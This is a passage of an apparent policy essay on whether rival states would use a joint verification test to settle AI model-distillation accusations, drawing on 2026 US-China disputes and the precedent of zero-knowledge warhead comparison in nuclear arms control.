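Current disputes give some reason to think that states would rarely use the test. The accusations of 2026 concern distillation, and most of the accused models that the US agencies name have open weights, so nobody needs a joint test to examine them. Governments can also impose sanctions without proof, or leave an accusation unresolved while they negotiate about other things. The US agencies published their advisory a few weeks before Xi's visit. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) noted that it could complicate relations,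 but the two leaders still agreed on the AI dialogue.

Nuclear arms control offers little encouragement as a precedent. Physicists demonstrated a zero-knowledge comparison of hidden objects in 2016, but no treaty has yet used one on warheads. Inspectors have had to rely on simpler measures such as counting missiles, even though the states involved had far more at stake than the ownership of a model.

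For now, rival states seem unlikely to use the test regularly. A joint test of two secret models requires both governments to want an answer, and in 2026 each had more to gain from its own version of events. A company such as Anthropic is more likely to use the test first, since it could compare its secret model with a rival's open one and publish a proof without either government's agreement.
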